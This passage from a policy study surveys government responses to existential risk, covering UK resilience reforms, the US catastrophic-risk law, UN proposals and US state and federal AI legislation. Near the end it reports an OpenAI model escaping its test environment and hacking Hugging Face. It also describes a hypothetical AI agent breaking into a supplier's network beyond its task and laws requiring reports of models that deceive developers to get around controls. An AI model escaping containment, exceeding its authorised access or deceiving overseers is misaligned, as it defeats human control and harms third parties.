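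Some of the new requests would bind future governments. Ord and colleagues wanted a law requiring each new government to set out a long-term strategy. They also wanted countries to commit a fixed share of national income to extreme risks, as NATO members do for defence. Once several countries had chief risk officers, the officers would meet every year to compare assessments.

Within a few months, the price of a proposed safety regulator for military software had risen from £538,000 to £5 million a year, and the pool of computing power, which Ord had not costed, was put at £35 million a year. The whole programme would still cost tens of millions a year, while Covid-19 had cost Britain over £300 billion in 2020 alone.

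In July 2021 the government asked for evidence for a new resilience strategy. Its consultation paper said it might "not be practicable for Government to plan for" statistically unlikely existential risks. The government expected the Oxford and Cambridge centres to monitor such risks instead.

In *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk*, Maas, Cooke and colleagues (2021) replied for the Cambridge centre. They agreed that nobody can usefully plan for a nearby exploding star, but thought many other dangers were much more likely than the government assumed. Models they cited put the chance of nuclear war as high as 1.17% a year. At that rate, a child born today has a nearly 60% chance of living through one. That figure covers nuclear wars of any size, so it is consistent with Ord's estimate of one in 1,000 for a nuclear war that permanently ruins humanity's future. They pointed out that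 American and European space agencies prepare for asteroid strikes, which are far less likely.

The Cambridge researchers were willing to monitor risks, but they asked what the government would do if they reported that a risk had increased. They wanted clear responsibilities inside government as well as outside monitoring.

They also put less weight on separate hazards than Ord had. A failed harvest, a conflict and a damaged port may each be manageable alone but disastrous together, so they asked officials to study how dangers combine and which parts of society would fail first. They considered inequality a cause of extreme risk, and recommended citizens' assemblies, which Cremer and Kemp had already proposed that year, to find out which risks the public most wants reduced. Tom Hobson was one of the group, and he and Corry later criticised the idea of existential security.

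### The Lords inquiry and the government's answer

Martin Rees, a founder of the Cambridge centre and a member of the House of Lords, had suggested a special committee on how Britain assesses and plans for risks. The Lords appointed one in October 2020. Its twelve members included Rees and Des Browne, a former defence secretary who was a visiting researcher at the centre. The committee heard 85 witnesses and received 99 written submissions.

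In *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (December 2021), a House of Lords committee found the system secretive, short-sighted and biased against unlikely disasters with severe effects. It recommended an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, headed by a government chief risk officer. This single body, outside the departments, would set standards, audit the government's preparations and publish independent analysis, combining most of Ord's second and third lines. The committee did not ask for his departmental units, or for an officer who could assign risks to ministers.

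It also preferred general resilience to planning for a list of separate dangers, arguing that a country with well-trained responders, informed citizens and spare capacity can cope better with a disaster nobody predicted.

The Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) accepted many of the recommendations and rejected only two. Those counts overstate the committee's success, because the government promised only to consider some proposals, including the chief risk officer. In January 2023 a minister told the Lords that the government had decided not to create a new body. By then the government had published a resilience framework and appointed a head of resilience.

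| Request | What the government did |
|---|---|
| A chief risk officer | Appointed a head of resilience within the Cabinet Office |
| An independent body to audit preparations | Declined, and relied on existing parliamentary committees |
| A risk assessment that looks further ahead | Extended it to as much as five years for some risks, but not for most malicious ones |
| More outside challenge | Commissioned a review by the Royal Academy of Engineering and consulted more experts |
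| A spending target for resilience | Agreed with the principle of investing, but set no target |
| Regular scrutiny by Parliament | Promised an annual statement on resilience |
| A new biosecurity strategy | Promised one for 2022 and published it in June 2023 |

The Cabinet Office exempted malicious risks from the longer horizon because it thought predictions about attackers became too uncertain after two years. An engineered pandemic released on purpose would therefore keep the two-year horizon, although it is among the largest risks on Ord's list. Rees complained in the debate that two years was too short for dangers that grow every year, and suggested planning about twenty years ahead.

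The UK Government dealt with part of this problem in 2025 with its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which complements the register of sudden emergencies by covering slow, lasting problems that wear down the economy, security or way of life. It lists 26 such risks, including the effects of AI, the growth of engineering biology, climate change and resistance to antibiotics. It assesses all of them except end-to-end encryption, which was still under review. It gives no probabilities, but uses workshops about possible futures and maps how each risk could make others worse.

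The analysis addresses much of the complaint about emerging dangers, but less of the complaint about unlikely ones. Solar storms and engineered pandemics arrive suddenly, so they belong in the other register, which still has the old difficulties with rare events. The analysis also creates no new duty to act, and its examples of countermeasures are not necessarily government policy.

Britain's position in 2026 still appears to be the one decided in 2023. The country has a head of resilience and better risk assessments, but no chief risk officer with power over ministers' plans and no independent institute for extreme risks.

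### Who can take credit

The government adopted several measures that existential-risk researchers had asked for, though not necessarily because they had asked. The Cabinet Office said it had already identified many of the improvements through its own reviews and a report by the National Audit Office, which checks public spending. A member of the Lords committee replied that ministers and officials had shown little sign of this while the inquiry was taking evidence.

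Many others had made similar requests. Oliver Letwin, a former cabinet minister, wanted an independent body set up by law. The statistician David Spiegelhalter, the chairman of the Nuclear Industry Association and the vice-chair of the National Preparedness Commission wanted some form of independent scrutiny. The House of Lords committee cites all four, but not Ord, when it argues for its new office. The title "chief risk officer" matches *Future Proof*, but is also the usual title in business. In July 2024 the public inquiry into Covid-19 also recommended an independent statutory body.

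The clearest influence is on the inquiry itself, which Rees prompted. Senior politicians also seem to have been listening. Maas and colleagues noted that Boris Johnson, then prime minister, quoted Ord in a speech to the United Nations in September 2021. On the same day the government published an AI strategy in which it promised to take the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. But quoting a researcher is easy, and neither the speech nor the strategy gave anyone new responsibility for the whole range of extreme risks.

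The government was fairly willing to accept changes that gave it more information. It resisted changes that would let anyone outside the normal chain of command judge or direct its work, even though a wide range of people wanted an independent body.

### Objections to a chief risk officer

The government objected to a chief risk officer because departments were already responsible for the risks in their areas, and it warned against "unintentionally diminishing the accountability of those most responsible for managing risk". If one officer were responsible for every risk, a minister whose plan failed could blame that officer.

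Ord and colleagues replied that the existing system lacked accountability because nobody made departments produce adequate plans, and the "tyranny of the urgent" then pushed risk aside. Under their scheme, ministers would remain responsible for their own risks and the officer would check on them. This is a good reply in principle, but their wording undermines it, since they also wanted the officer to have "overall responsibility" for risk management. The objection has less force against the Lords' version, in which the officer would mainly analyse, set standards and audit.

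A new office could also become isolated, and other officials might treat extreme risks as somebody else's job. In 2017 the Oxford team raised the same worry about a United Nations office. The proposed remedies were the departmental units and the oversight committee. But the units might create divisions of their own, because each would handle one hazard, while the most serious disasters affect several departments.

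Widening the remit of the National Audit Office was a cheaper option, but Ord and his co-authors thought it could provide the audit and not the specialist knowledge. The minister in the House of Lords debate preferred existing parliamentary committees. Arbuthnot thought that without independent challenge the government risked becoming complacent again, as it had before Covid-19.

Money may be a bigger obstacle. Letwin told the inquiry that neither a minister nor a ministry for resilience would ever solve the problem, because the Treasury would deny them funds. He said it would always rather spend on something that is happening than on something that might. A chief risk officer with £4 million to spend could not strengthen the electricity grid without the Treasury's help. Letwin proposed a legally independent body that would report every year and embarrass the government publicly. That might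 work, but it relies on journalists and voters taking an interest in disasters that have not happened.

The model also has a mixed record in business. Banks' risk departments and auditors did not prevent the financial crisis of 2007–08. Supporters can answer that some banks ignored their risk officers, which is why Ord wanted the job to carry so much authority.

In his evidence to the Lords, Ord said that philanthropists might contribute about £5 million, and that about 20 experts were interested in leading or working in the new bodies. This made the scheme cheaper and quicker to start. But private donors would then help fund the people who decide which dangers the state should worry about, and some of those people would probably come from the organisations that had proposed the scheme. The later idea of an endowed institute that answers to Parliament would reduce this problem, provided the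 endowment came from public money.

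## Laws and proposals in the United States, the United Nations and elsewhere, 2022–2026

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which became US law on 23 December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill, ordered the government to study extreme risks. A month later, the British government told the House of Lords that it would not create a new body for such risks. The US Act uses the field's terms but gives them a narrower meaning. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* defines existential risk as the potential for "an outcome that would result in human extinction". A permanent collapse that left survivors would count only as a global catastrophe.

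### What the American law requires

The Act gives the work to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which leads disaster relief. They must coordinate with senior officials across the government, including the national security adviser and the heads of NASA and the Geological Survey.

Their first task is a report to Congress, due by 23 December 2023 and then every ten years. It must include an estimate of the combined risk of global catastrophe and extinction over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences, and the same for the most worrying individual threats where credible estimates are possible. It must also include a list of very unlikely dangers, a forecast of whether the total risk will rise or fall over ten years, and recommendations for any new laws that would help officials assess it.

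The second task the Act sets is to plan how to keep the civilian population alive after a catastrophe. This plan is an annex to each of the operational plans that federal agencies already have for working together in disasters. Planners must assume that several kinds of infrastructure have failed, which may include power, water, transport, communications and hospitals. They must also assume that state and local governments are as badly hit or barely functioning, and that the armed forces are fighting elsewhere or otherwise unable to help much. The annex must therefore cover aid from allied countries, public alerts when danger is high, and ways to help households manage without government relief.

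FEMA must test the strategy in a national exercise within a year of adding the annex, and the department must report to Congress within a year of the exercise. But the U.S. Code sets no deadline for adding the annex, so officials could delay it, and therefore the exercise and the report, without missing a deadline.

The Act counts as preparedness planning under the two questions about procedure and content. It gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate the required assessments and reports. It also calls for recommendations on "additional authorities" that agencies might need to carry out the strategy. These recommendations could include emergency powers, which Congress would have to grant in separate legislation.

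### Who pressed for it, and what Congress removed

Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the bill in June 2022, mainly in response to Covid-19. In a press release from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Portman, Peters Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared*, Portman said the pandemic had revealed deadly risks that the country was not ready for. The release also mentions AI systems "gone awry", biotechnology accidents and solar flares.

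Some of the pressure for the bill came from a lobbying group. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Action Fund on Technology & Emerging Risk* shows that the fund lobbied on both the Senate and House versions. One of its lobbyists had run individual and community preparedness at FEMA and had been seconded to the Senate committee that handled the bill. Another had been chief of staff to Mike Rogers, a former chairman of the House intelligence committee. Rogers argued publicly for the bill with Brad Carson, a former Under Secretary of the Army. They complained that separate agencies tracked asteroids, pandemics and weapons of mass destruction, but nobody had ever assessed the dangers together.

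The Federation of American Scientists' *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats* supported the bill on cost grounds. It compared the $16 trillion Covid-19 had cost the United States with the $65 billion the White House wanted for preventing the next pandemic. On those figures, the spending would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of another such pandemic by about 0.4 percentage points.

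The field's influence on the bill's text is harder to trace. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' report on the bill, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), cites the Global Challenges Foundation for its list of current dangers. Its other main source is a 2021 forecast by the National Intelligence Council, which had itself taken up the idea of existential risk.

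The committee's version was stronger than the law Congress passed. It required the President to set up an interagency committee within 90 days, co-chaired by a senior representative of the President. It also required the strategy to be public and a second report on "continuity of government", meaning the plans that keep a government working after an attack or disaster. The enacted text contains none of these three provisions.

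Supporters described the bill in national security terms, and Carson and Rogers called continuity planning the "last line of defense". This resembles what the Copenhagen School calls a securitizing move, but the result was reports, a plan and an exercise. The committee reported that the bill would have no regulatory impact, and the Congressional Budget Office found that it placed no mandates on private companies.

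### RAND's assessment of six hazards

The department and FEMA assigned the assessment to a research centre that RAND, a large American policy institute, runs for them. RAND's *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* announced the results on 31 October 2024, ten months after the deadline for the report to Congress.

*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviews unclassified studies of six hazards, found through keyword searches of research databases. It takes the hazards from the Act's examples, interprets "emerging technologies" as AI and synthetic biology, and covers synthetic biology under pandemics. Solar storms are not among the six, although it uses one to illustrate how governments can reduce a risk at different stages.

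For each hazard, they considered four kinds of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, social instability, and the loss of human capabilities such as health or control over one's surroundings. They included the last three because an event that killed relatively few people could still bring down governments.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Expected change in risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Increasing, by an unknown amount |
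| Asteroid or comet impact | An object about 3 km wide roughly every 10 million years | Constant or decreasing |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | Increasing |
| Climate change | Less than 1% for warming above 4°C | Increasing |
| Severe pandemic | Natural pandemics becoming more frequent; little evidence on engineered ones | Increasing |
| Supervolcano | A super-eruption about every 15,000 years | Constant |

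Willis and colleagues concluded that global catastrophic risk had risen in recent years and would probably keep rising. They also thought the hazards could make one another worse. A pandemic might weaken governments enough to raise the risk of war, for example, and a country recovering from a nuclear war would struggle to deflect an asteroid.

The researchers centred the assessment on descriptions of how each catastrophe might unfold, rather than on probabilities. These descriptions let officials see where they could intervene and which steps nobody understands. The researchers argued that the evidence on several hazards was too thin to support probabilities, and that experts' best guesses would not help much with dangers as new or as poorly understood as AI. They also thought that ranking such different processes by a single number would hide more than it revealed.

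Their caution seems justified for climate change. Ord's 2021 plan for Britain assumed a roughly 5% chance of more than six degrees of warming, whereas RAND reports a less than 1% chance of more than four. Such estimates depend heavily on the period and emissions assumed.

But without probabilities, governments can't apply a cost-benefit test like the one Shulman and Thornley proposed, which needs at least a rough estimate of the risk. Congress asked for a combined estimate over 30 years, but the researchers left it out of the tasks they took on. Even simple estimates can help governments compare natural hazards. At RAND's rates, the chance of a super-eruption within 30 years is about one in 500, and that of a 3 km asteroid is about one in 330,000. Yet the United States has a programme to find and deflect asteroids, while no organised international effort watches for super-eruptions. Part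 of the reason is that engineers have a plausible way to deflect an asteroid, whereas the proposals for a supervolcano are less plausible and include using flying robots to suck up the ash.

AI was the only hazard for which the researchers found no technical or logistical options ready to use. They marked response and recovery as "not applicable" because nobody knows what an AI catastrophe would look like. In their table of possible measures, they list a pause in AI development until safety protocols exist, but they do not recommend it. Such a pause would be restrictive regulation if a government imposed it by law.

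The recommendations themselves are routine. Governments should:

- build comprehensive assessments into the way they manage these risks;
- fund a coordinated research programme;
- make plans where the evidence is good enough;
- expand international cooperation;
- design other plans to cope with uncertainty that research cannot remove.

The third recommendation does not fit the Act well. Willis and colleagues would start with hazards that are well understood and mostly regional, such as small asteroids and stronger hurricanes, because existing plans can be adapted to them. Congress had asked for a plan that begins after power, water and local government have failed, whatever the cause. Such a plan can be written without estimating the probability of each hazard, so the weak evidence on AI or engineered pandemics is no reason to delay it.

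### What followed the assessment

The department based its report to Congress on RAND's, according to Founders Pledge's *Reducing global risks*. Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs give away part of their wealth, helped launch Global Shield with a grant of $550,000. In September 2024 members of Congress and staff from FEMA and RAND attended a summit Global Shield held on carrying out the Act.

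Global Shield also worked with Congress to require a new review of plans for keeping federal agencies running in an emergency. The review restores part of the continuity report that Congress had dropped in 2022. This account comes from the group's funder, which has a reason to emphasise its success, but the request was narrow enough that a small organisation could plausibly have made the difference.

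There is little public record of the annex or the exercise. This is weak evidence of inaction, because the law as enacted does not require the strategy to be public.

Meanwhile FEMA's future became uncertain, leaving the agency little reason to put a plan for the collapse of civilisation first. Lee, Horn and Webster (2026), analysts at the Congressional Research Service, described calls to eliminate the agency in its current form, and a reform bill that a House committee had approved by 57 votes to 3. That bill would take FEMA out of the Department of Homeland Security, separating the two bodies that the Act requires to work together. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service's *Fixing Emergency Management for Americans Act of 2025* (2026) still described numerous calls for reform.

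Another weakness is the ten-year cycle, which is reasonable for supervolcanoes but too long for AI. The next report is due in December 2033, and the 2024 assessment already describes a much earlier stage of AI.

### The United Nations and the Emergency Platform

Existential-risk organisations helped produce official analysis at the United Nations. UNDRR's *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023) covers hazards that can grow into global or existential catastrophes. The Simon Institute paid for the report's literature review and survey, and the report credits Shahar Avin of the Cambridge centre, among others. Cambridge researchers prepared another review for UNDRR and the International Science Council in 2025.

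The 2023 report, like others of its kind, does not oblige states to act. It starts from the idea that human choices drive risk and examines how to govern those drivers. This is riskification in Corry's sense, since it concerns the conditions that make harm possible. UNDRR's definition of existential risk, which Willis and colleagues quote, also includes "the irreversible end of development", so it is closer to Bostrom's definition than the American one is.

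In 2021 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed an Emergency Platform for "complex global shocks", crises that hit many countries and several parts of society at once. A policy brief in March 2023 gave the details. Such a shock might be a pandemic, the release of a biological agent, a breakdown of global digital networks, a disaster in space that disabled systems on Earth, or an event that nobody had foreseen.

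The proposal looks borderline because the Secretary-General could have triggered it without a vote by states at the time. The General Assembly would have given him standing authority to decide alone when a shock was severe enough. He would have consulted the presidents of the General Assembly and the Security Council, the countries most affected and others before deciding.

The platform would have given the Secretary-General little power, however. He could have convened governments, United Nations agencies, development banks, companies and charities, asked them for commitments, and reported on whether they kept them, but he could not have ordered a state to act, spent its money or sent anyone across its border. The platform would have had no permanent staff, and each activation would have ended after a limited period unless he extended it.

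The closest existing model for the Emergency Platform is the World Health Organization, whose head can declare an international health emergency after hearing from an expert committee. The head can then issue recommendations, but countries are free to ignore them, as many did with travel advice in 2020. Most people accept such arrangements in ordinary times, so the Emergency Platform would have been a routine institutional reform. Hobson and Corry fear that whoever declares a planetary emergency will also choose the remedy, but the Secretary-General could only have chosen whom to invite to the platform, and the participants would have agreed on what to do.

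Many governments still disliked the platform. Some thought it would duplicate existing bodies, and others feared that a vague definition of a shock would let the United Nations interfere in their affairs. Early drafts of the Pact for the Future, which leaders adopted in New York in September 2024, included the platform, but the final text does not. It asks the Secretary-General to consider, in consultation with member states, how to strengthen the response to complex global shocks under the authority he already has.

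Russia objected even to this and proposed a last-minute amendment against intervention in matters of domestic jurisdiction. The General Assembly voted 143 to 7 not to consider it. The episode suggests that states will resist letting an international official even call a meeting if they cannot decide when he does so.

### Treaties that wait for a warning sign

Catherine Rhodes and Luke Kemp suggested exploring "tail risk treaties", which would demand far more of states because members would commit in advance to rapid action if warning signs appeared. Such treaties are politically attractive because governments that refuse to make deep cuts in emissions today might promise now to make them if an ice sheet begins to collapse, each hoping that it will never have to keep the promise.

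Rhodes and Kemp did not specify who would decide that the signs had appeared, so the idea covers several different treaties. One design would use a measured threshold, as the 1974 agreement behind the International Energy Agency does. If its members' oil supply falls by 7%, each must cut demand by 7%, and if it falls by 12%, each must cut demand by 10%. Governments can stop this only by a special majority vote. In practice, they have generally preferred to decide case by case on joint releases from their oil stocks, as they did in 1991 and 2022.

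Another design would let the members decide by vote. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds majority can speed up the phase-out of a chemical that the treaty already covers, and the decision binds countries that voted against it. They consented to this procedure when they joined, so it is still restrictive regulation. A scientific panel could also make the decision, but governments that would not let the Secretary-General call a meeting seem unlikely to give a panel the authority to close their power stations.

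The signs of a climate catastrophe are harder to measure than oil supply. Willis and colleagues consider it deeply uncertain whether, and at what threshold, ocean and atmospheric circulation would shift to a new state. A low warning level would produce false alarms that members would begin to ignore, while a high one might be crossed only after the change had become irreversible. Emission cuts that began only at the warning would also be too slow to reverse the warming.

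This delay affects how a tail risk treaty should be classified. If it triggered faster emission cuts by its members, it would be entirely restrictive regulation. But members who had waited for the warning would want a fast response, most likely solar geoengineering. A treaty that let them use it despite objections from non-members would be an exceptional measure, because it would change those countries' weather without their consent. Penalties for non-members would raise a milder form of the same problem. The drafters would therefore need to list the permitted responses in advance, while governments can still debate them calmly.

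### What a small country can do

New Zealand has little influence over nuclear war or AI, and by the public-goods argument it has little reason to pay to prevent catastrophes from either. With about 0.06% of the world's people, it would get about $60 million of the benefit from the Global Priorities Project's hypothetical $10 billion disease-monitoring scheme. It has more reason to pay for preparation, because a country that can feed itself after a catastrophe keeps most of the benefit.

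It is also well placed to survive. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, two New Zealand researchers who study catastrophic risk, have ranked it among the islands best suited to preserve a population through an extreme pandemic. Wilson and his colleagues also found that the food it normally exports could more than feed its people even if a severe nuclear winter cut farm output by about 60%. (In a nuclear winter, soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and cools the Earth.)

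The country's main weakness is its dependence on trade. It closed its only oil refinery in 2022 and now imports all its refined fuel. Tractors, milk tankers and fishing boats need diesel, so if imports stopped, farms could have plenty of food but no way to get it to the cities.

An ordinary risk assessment can easily miss a distant catastrophe because officials look for hazards that strike the country directly. New Zealand has plenty of these, including earthquakes, eruptions and floods, but a war in the Northern Hemisphere might harm the country without damaging a single building there. Critics argued in 2025 that the national risk assessments still left out global catastrophes of this kind. In Britain, the criticism was mainly about a short time horizon and a bias toward recent events. Looking further ahead would not help New Zealand much if its assessment covered only disasters that begin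 at home or nearby.

Boyd and Wilson have proposed routine institutional reforms and preparedness planning. They want a parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks who is independent of ministers, like New Zealand's commissioner for the environment. They also want plans for rationing fuel, growing crops for biofuel, and keeping up trade with Australia if more distant partners disappear. Writing a rationing plan is routine, but the power to ration would need the same scrutiny as any other emergency power. The same preparations would also help in a much smaller disruption to shipping, so the argument for them does not depend on longtermism or on the probability of extinction.

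### A treaty on autonomous weapons

The Future of Life Institute has campaigned for years for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. In 2026 it was still pressing governments to negotiate one, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the head of the International Committee of the Red Cross had jointly asked states to do by that year.

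The proposed treaty would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly or whose effects their users cannot adequately predict. It would require human control of other autonomous weapons and limit where, for how long and against what they may operate. The institute worries that cheap autonomous drones could become weapons of mass destruction, because one person could release thousands of them, and that machines fighting at high speed could start a war without anyone deciding to.

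The proposed treaty on autonomous weapons is conventional arms control. Governments would negotiate it, parliaments would ratify it, and it would bind only the states that joined. It has no provisions for using force against outsiders, the feature that made Bostrom's 2002 proposal exceptional. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for about a decade under the same Geneva convention that banned blinding lasers. Those talks work by consensus, so a few military powers can prevent agreement, as they can in the bioweapons talks. Supporters have therefore also turned to the UN General Assembly, which voted 166 to 3 in December 2024 to hold further consultations in New York. A treaty made there could go ahead without the objectors, but some of them are developing the weapons.

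Enforcement would be difficult even among members. An inspector can recognise a landmine or a laser, but a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software, which the owner could change after the inspector left.

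## Rules for AI developers, 2023–2026

The Future of Life Institute, one of the main campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons, also made the field's best-known request about AI. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking all AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Companies could keep improving the systems they already had. If the companies did not agree to the pause, the letter said, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium". Fortune (2023) reported that the letter called for a "verifiable" pause but did not explain how to verify it.

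A voluntary pause would involve no government measure. The moratorium is harder to classify because the letter did not specify how governments should impose it. A temporary ban on large training runs, passed by a legislature, would be restrictive regulation. But the institute wanted the pause to start immediately, and few legislatures could pass such a law before the pause was due to end. To act in time, a government would probably have used executive powers. If it had also suspended normal procedure, the moratorium would have been an exceptional measure.

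No government tried to impose the proposed six-month pause on AI development. Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023) reported that the letter had more than 30,000 signatures by September. In November, Marketplace's *You realized the AI you're creating may be dangerous. Now what?* (2023) noted that there had been no moratorium, although President Biden had just issued an executive order on AI.

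Three weeks after the letter, the Future of Life Institute published *Policymaking In The Pause* (2023), a policy paper on what governments should do. Stein-Perlman's *FLI report* (2023) lists the paper's seven recommendations. The table also classifies each one.

| Recommendation | Class |
|---|---|
| Require third-party audits and certification | Restrictive regulation |
| Regulate access to computing power | Restrictive regulation |
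| Establish capable national AI agencies | Routine institutional reform; any new powers depend on their content |
| Establish liability for harm caused by AI | Restrictive regulation |
| Prevent and track leaks of AI models | Restrictive if it binds companies |
| Spend more on technical safety research | Routine institutional reform |
| Develop standards for AI-generated content | Routine, unless the standards are binding |

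The seven recommendations do not include a pause, and they are much closer than the letter to what legislators later debated. The institute kept returning to them. Future of Life Institute (2024) gave the US Senate recommendations on testing, liability and the security of computing power.

### How the rules work

Most laws on advanced AI define which developers they cover by a compute threshold, a minimum number of calculations used to train a model. California and New York set theirs at 10<sup>26</sup>. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for every token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters would cross the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

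Developers can estimate this figure before they start training, so they know whether the law will apply. But as training methods improve, a very capable model could fall outside the law. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that once needed 10<sup>26</sup> calculations would need only about 10<sup>25</sup> two years later.

Under licensing, a developer needs government approval before it trains or releases a model, much as a drug company does before it sells a medicine. The developer submits test results, and the regulator approves the model, refuses it or attaches conditions. OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models early in the debate, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

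Under a weaker arrangement, the developer decides when to release a model but has to let outsiders check its work. These auditors might examine whether the company follows its own safety rules, or test the model directly. In one version, the government would authorise private "independent verification organisations" to certify models. Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*, an account of a panel discussion, compares the certificate to the safety mark on electrical goods. A certificate could help courts decide whether a developer had been careful and insurers set premiums.

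If developers choose and pay their own auditors in a private market, a strict auditor may lose customers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposals for federal law, points out that there are only about five leading laboratories. Government assessors might therefore be faster and more independent than a new auditing industry. But a testing requirement will be weak if the agency responsible for it lacks the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

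Incident reporting and whistleblower protection help officials learn of problems that audits miss. A company might have to report within days that a model had escaped its controls. An engineer who told the authorities when managers kept quiet could sue the company if it retaliated.

*Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, recommends strict liability for some AI harms and compulsory insurance for some uses. Suppose an AI agent told to repair one company's software breaks into a supplier's network to fetch a file and causes $20 million of damage. Under ordinary negligence law, the supplier would have to show that the developer had failed to take reasonable care, which is difficult when nobody agrees on what that means. Under strict liability, the supplier would need to show only that the model caused the damage.

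Insurance matters because a bankrupt company cannot pay its victims. Esvelt had asked for the same combination of liability and insurance for scientists who disclose dangerous viruses. Liability is a weak defence against extinction because nobody would be left to sue, so it has to work by making companies more careful about smaller accidents.

### California and New York

California's SB 1047 contained most of these instruments. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train. Developers would have had to assess the risks, put safeguards in place, keep the ability to shut a model down and undergo outside audits. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. It would also have protected whistleblowers, let the state's attorney general sue, and created a Board of Frontier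 Models to oversee the industry.

In California, an outside group that promotes a bill from the start is called its sponsor. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, named three sponsors: Economic Security Project Action, the youth-led group Encode Justice (now Encode AI) and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The last is the political arm of an organisation that works on catastrophic risks from AI, so an existential-risk group helped bring the bill forward.

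The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, when a smaller model in a sensitive setting might be just as dangerous. He still saw a case for acting early, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur".

Legislators in several states then proposed less demanding bills. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that these bills focused more on transparency and less on liability. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a bill in Michigan all included a requirement that large developers publish their safety policies.

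Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Wiener again wrote the bill and named Encode AI, Economic Security Action California and the Secure AI Project as sponsors. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. All developers above the compute threshold must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger.

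SB 53 dropped the two strongest parts of SB 1047, the ban on dangerous releases and the compulsory audits. A company can comply by writing a modest plan and keeping to it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company large enough to need a plan.

The RAISE Act went through a similar change. Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes proposed it, and the version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law, and signed it in December. Developers get only 72 hours to report an incident, and a new state office will oversee them. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that in both states developers must also report some cases in which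 a model deceives them to get around controls.

Illinois followed in 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety plans and incident reporting. The laws are only mildly restrictive, because they impose far more disclosure requirements than prohibitions.

California soon considered going further. According to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, the state published recommendations for mandatory baseline standards on 18 November 2026, two years after the veto. Its proposals included emergency shutdowns, so the state was again discussing powers to stop a dangerous model.

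### The FRONTIER Act and the fight over state law

Much of the early argument in Washington was about preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would preempt state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

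In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal framework yet but thought its preemption of state law would make it harmful overall. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling" (quoted in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Washington Examiner).

Seven weeks later, the sponsors introduced a revised part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, it would also have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment. The bill would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for the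 most advanced models, while mostly leaving states free to regulate how people use AI.

Several groups welcomed the July bill. *What They're Saying*, a press release from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bill, quotes Bullock calling it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Nathan Calvin, Encode AI's general counsel, considered it a step in the right direction but thought important problems remained. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes auditing, wanted state laws to remain in force until their federal replacements were ready. Sponsors choose favourable comments for their press releases, but even these comments include reservations.

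Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, was more critical. It objected that the bill would override state laws immediately, even though the new market for private audits would take years to develop. It also objected that the preemption had no end date and that developers would still decide whether to release a dangerous model. The suspension power only partly addresses the last objection, because officials would have to notice the danger and step in.

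The July bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan records no later action (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In August, Suhas Subramanyam, one of its sponsors, wanted a committee vote in September and hoped to add rules on containing models to the bill (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). An OpenAI model had recently escaped its test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

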